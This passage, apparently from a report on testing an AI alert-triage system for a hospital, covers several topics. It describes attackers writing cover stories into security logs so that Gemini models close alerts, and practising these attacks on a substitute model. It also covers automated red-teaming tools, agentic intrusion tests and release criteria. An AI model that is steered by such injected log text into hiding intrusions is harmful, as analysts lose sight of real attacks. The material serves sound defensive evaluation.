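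The intruder could avoid this by practising on another model. Canale took texts written against the two Gemini models and tried them on a small model trained for triage, from which the attacker had never received a verdict. The small model closed 5 of 34 attacks without any added text, and 11 when the attacker could choose the best of those texts.

Attacking the complete design was harder. Gemini 4's decisions determined whether 25 of the attacks reached the analysts, and eight of these had an alert containing text that the intruder could write. The attacker had four tries at hiding each of seven of them and hid none. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack still reached the analysts. When Canale reran the eighth attack without any added text, Gemini 4 closed its only alert, which it had kept the first time. The hospital should repeat important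 tests because a model may give different results on identical evidence.

### What seven failed attacks can establish

Losing none of seven attacks is encouraging, but seven is a very small number. If each attack has the same chance p of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one for which this chance is 5%:

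(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

| Attacks tried, none successful | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attacker who succeeds one time in ten would fail in all seven attempts almost half the time, and one who succeeds one time in three would still fail in all seven about 6% of the time. The second row covers the 25 attacks that Gemini 4 judged in the first three simulated periods. Gemini 4 lost none of them, but most did not come from an adaptive attacker. The 11% bound therefore applies to the model's ordinary mistakes, and the hospital can't add the two groups together to claim 32 successful defences. In three later periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

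The seven attacks weren't fully independent either, because they came from one simulator, faced the same triage model, and used cover stories written by a single small model. If the hospital tested 59 slightly different versions of one cover story, that would be closer to one trial than to 59. The bound also applies only to the attacker in the test. A more capable attacker, or one with 20 tries instead of four, could succeed much more often.

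The computing cost is no obstacle to a larger test. Canale's attack on the complete design cost $0.79 in model calls, so 59 attacks at the same price would cost about $47. Most of the effort would go into designing attacks that differ in ways that matter.

### Automated red teaming

Language models can produce many of these attacks. OpenAI has trained an internal model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. It sends a text, observes the response and tries again. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained it alongside a varied set of defending models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. That test did not measure how well the model resists cover stories in security logs.

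The method has also found problems in a working product. After automated red teaming discovered a new class of attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas (unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue), OpenAI updated the agent in December 2025 with a retrained model and stronger protection around it.

Other research groups have built similar attackers. *PISmith* (2026) describes one trained against eight defences. None of them both resisted the attacks and kept the protected model useful for ordinary work. The hospital should therefore test every new defence with harmless alerts as well as attacks.

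A strong defence can make an automated attacker look weaker than it could become. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that an attack model learns from its successes, so it has little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails. One earlier method also trains the attacker against an undefended model, so that it succeeds often enough to improve. The hospital can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI has not released the model or its full training method.

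Trained attackers also tend to repeat similar attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent methods counter this by encouraging differences in wording, but a thousand rewordings of one cover story may all fail for the same reason. *AutoPI* instead uses a list of techniques to guide its attacker towards substantially different ideas.

Automated attackers are less reliable when they have to carry out a whole intrusion. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents access to one computer in an isolated test network and asked them to reach a protected file on another. The researchers divided each of two scenarios into nine or ten steps and defined the evidence that would confirm each step. The agents completed more steps when experts had written the plan, but often failed even then. They issued faulty commands, mishandled passwords and lost track of what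 they had done, and the test network was sometimes unstable.

If such an agent fails to steal the hospital's test records, the defence may not be the reason. The testers should first run the attack with the defence switched off, and credit the defence with a later failure only if the first run succeeded. This would also reveal faults in the test network. For the most serious outcomes, the hospital should add a few days of work by human experts who know the design, since the competition suggests that people will find some attacks that the software misses.

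### Release criteria

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Each measure needs its own limit, because in a combined score a shorter alert queue could make up for a missed attack. The limits below are invented examples.

| Measure | Limit for release | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost attacks | None of 59 distinct attacks | Adaptive attacker with eight tries at each |
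| Wrong containments | None on protected systems and at most one a day elsewhere | 30 days of real events, with actions recorded but not carried out |
| Analyst load | At most 75 cases per analyst a day | Real alerts, with and without a flood of decoys |
| Held-out attack types | At least half detected, and no fewer than with the current version | Attacks that the detection team has never seen |

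An attack counts as lost only if no alert about it reaches an analyst. The testers should choose attacks that the sensors detect, so that this measure reflects what happens after detection. The last row covers attacks that the sensors miss.

The test of containment needs real events because attacks were so common in Canale's simulated company that an overeager policy would look better there than in a hospital. Even if the software makes no mistake involving a protected system in 30 days of real events, the true rate could still be about one every ten days. That rate would be unacceptable for the records server, so a person should still approve any action against it.

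Analysts' workload includes real attacks as well as false alerts. Canale's recommended design opened an average of 4.3 cases for each attack it detected, compared with 1.2 for hand-tuned rules. The hospital should group cases about the same attack before they reach the queue.

The test must also use alert thresholds that the hospital chose beforehand. Canale set a threshold on three simulated periods to keep false alerts within ten a day, then applied it to seven others. The average rose to 11 false alerts a day, and four of the seven periods exceeded the limit. If the analysts can handle 75 cases a day, the hospital should therefore aim for fewer than 75 in testing.

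The limit on held-out attack types would have stopped Canale's design, which detected 88% of familiar types but only 17% of new ones. Its overall rate of 61% would have passed a minimum of 50%. Rejecting the design could still be a mistake if the hospital's current version detects even fewer attacks. The hospital might then release the new version with less authority, for example by having the software block the model from closing any alert that contains signals absent from its training history. Canale suggests this rule for locally trained models but did not test it.

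Once the detection team has studied a held-out attack and written a rule for it, that attack belongs in the regression test. Canale's added measures of data theft raised the share of attacks detected from 61% to 69%, but the increase doesn't show how the design would handle an unfamiliar attack. Someone outside the detection team should write new attacks for each major release and keep them private until the test.

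An urgent fix can't wait for 30 days of observation. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, the hospital could run the regression test, release the fix with its automatic containment switched off, and let analysts approve its actions until the remaining tests are complete.
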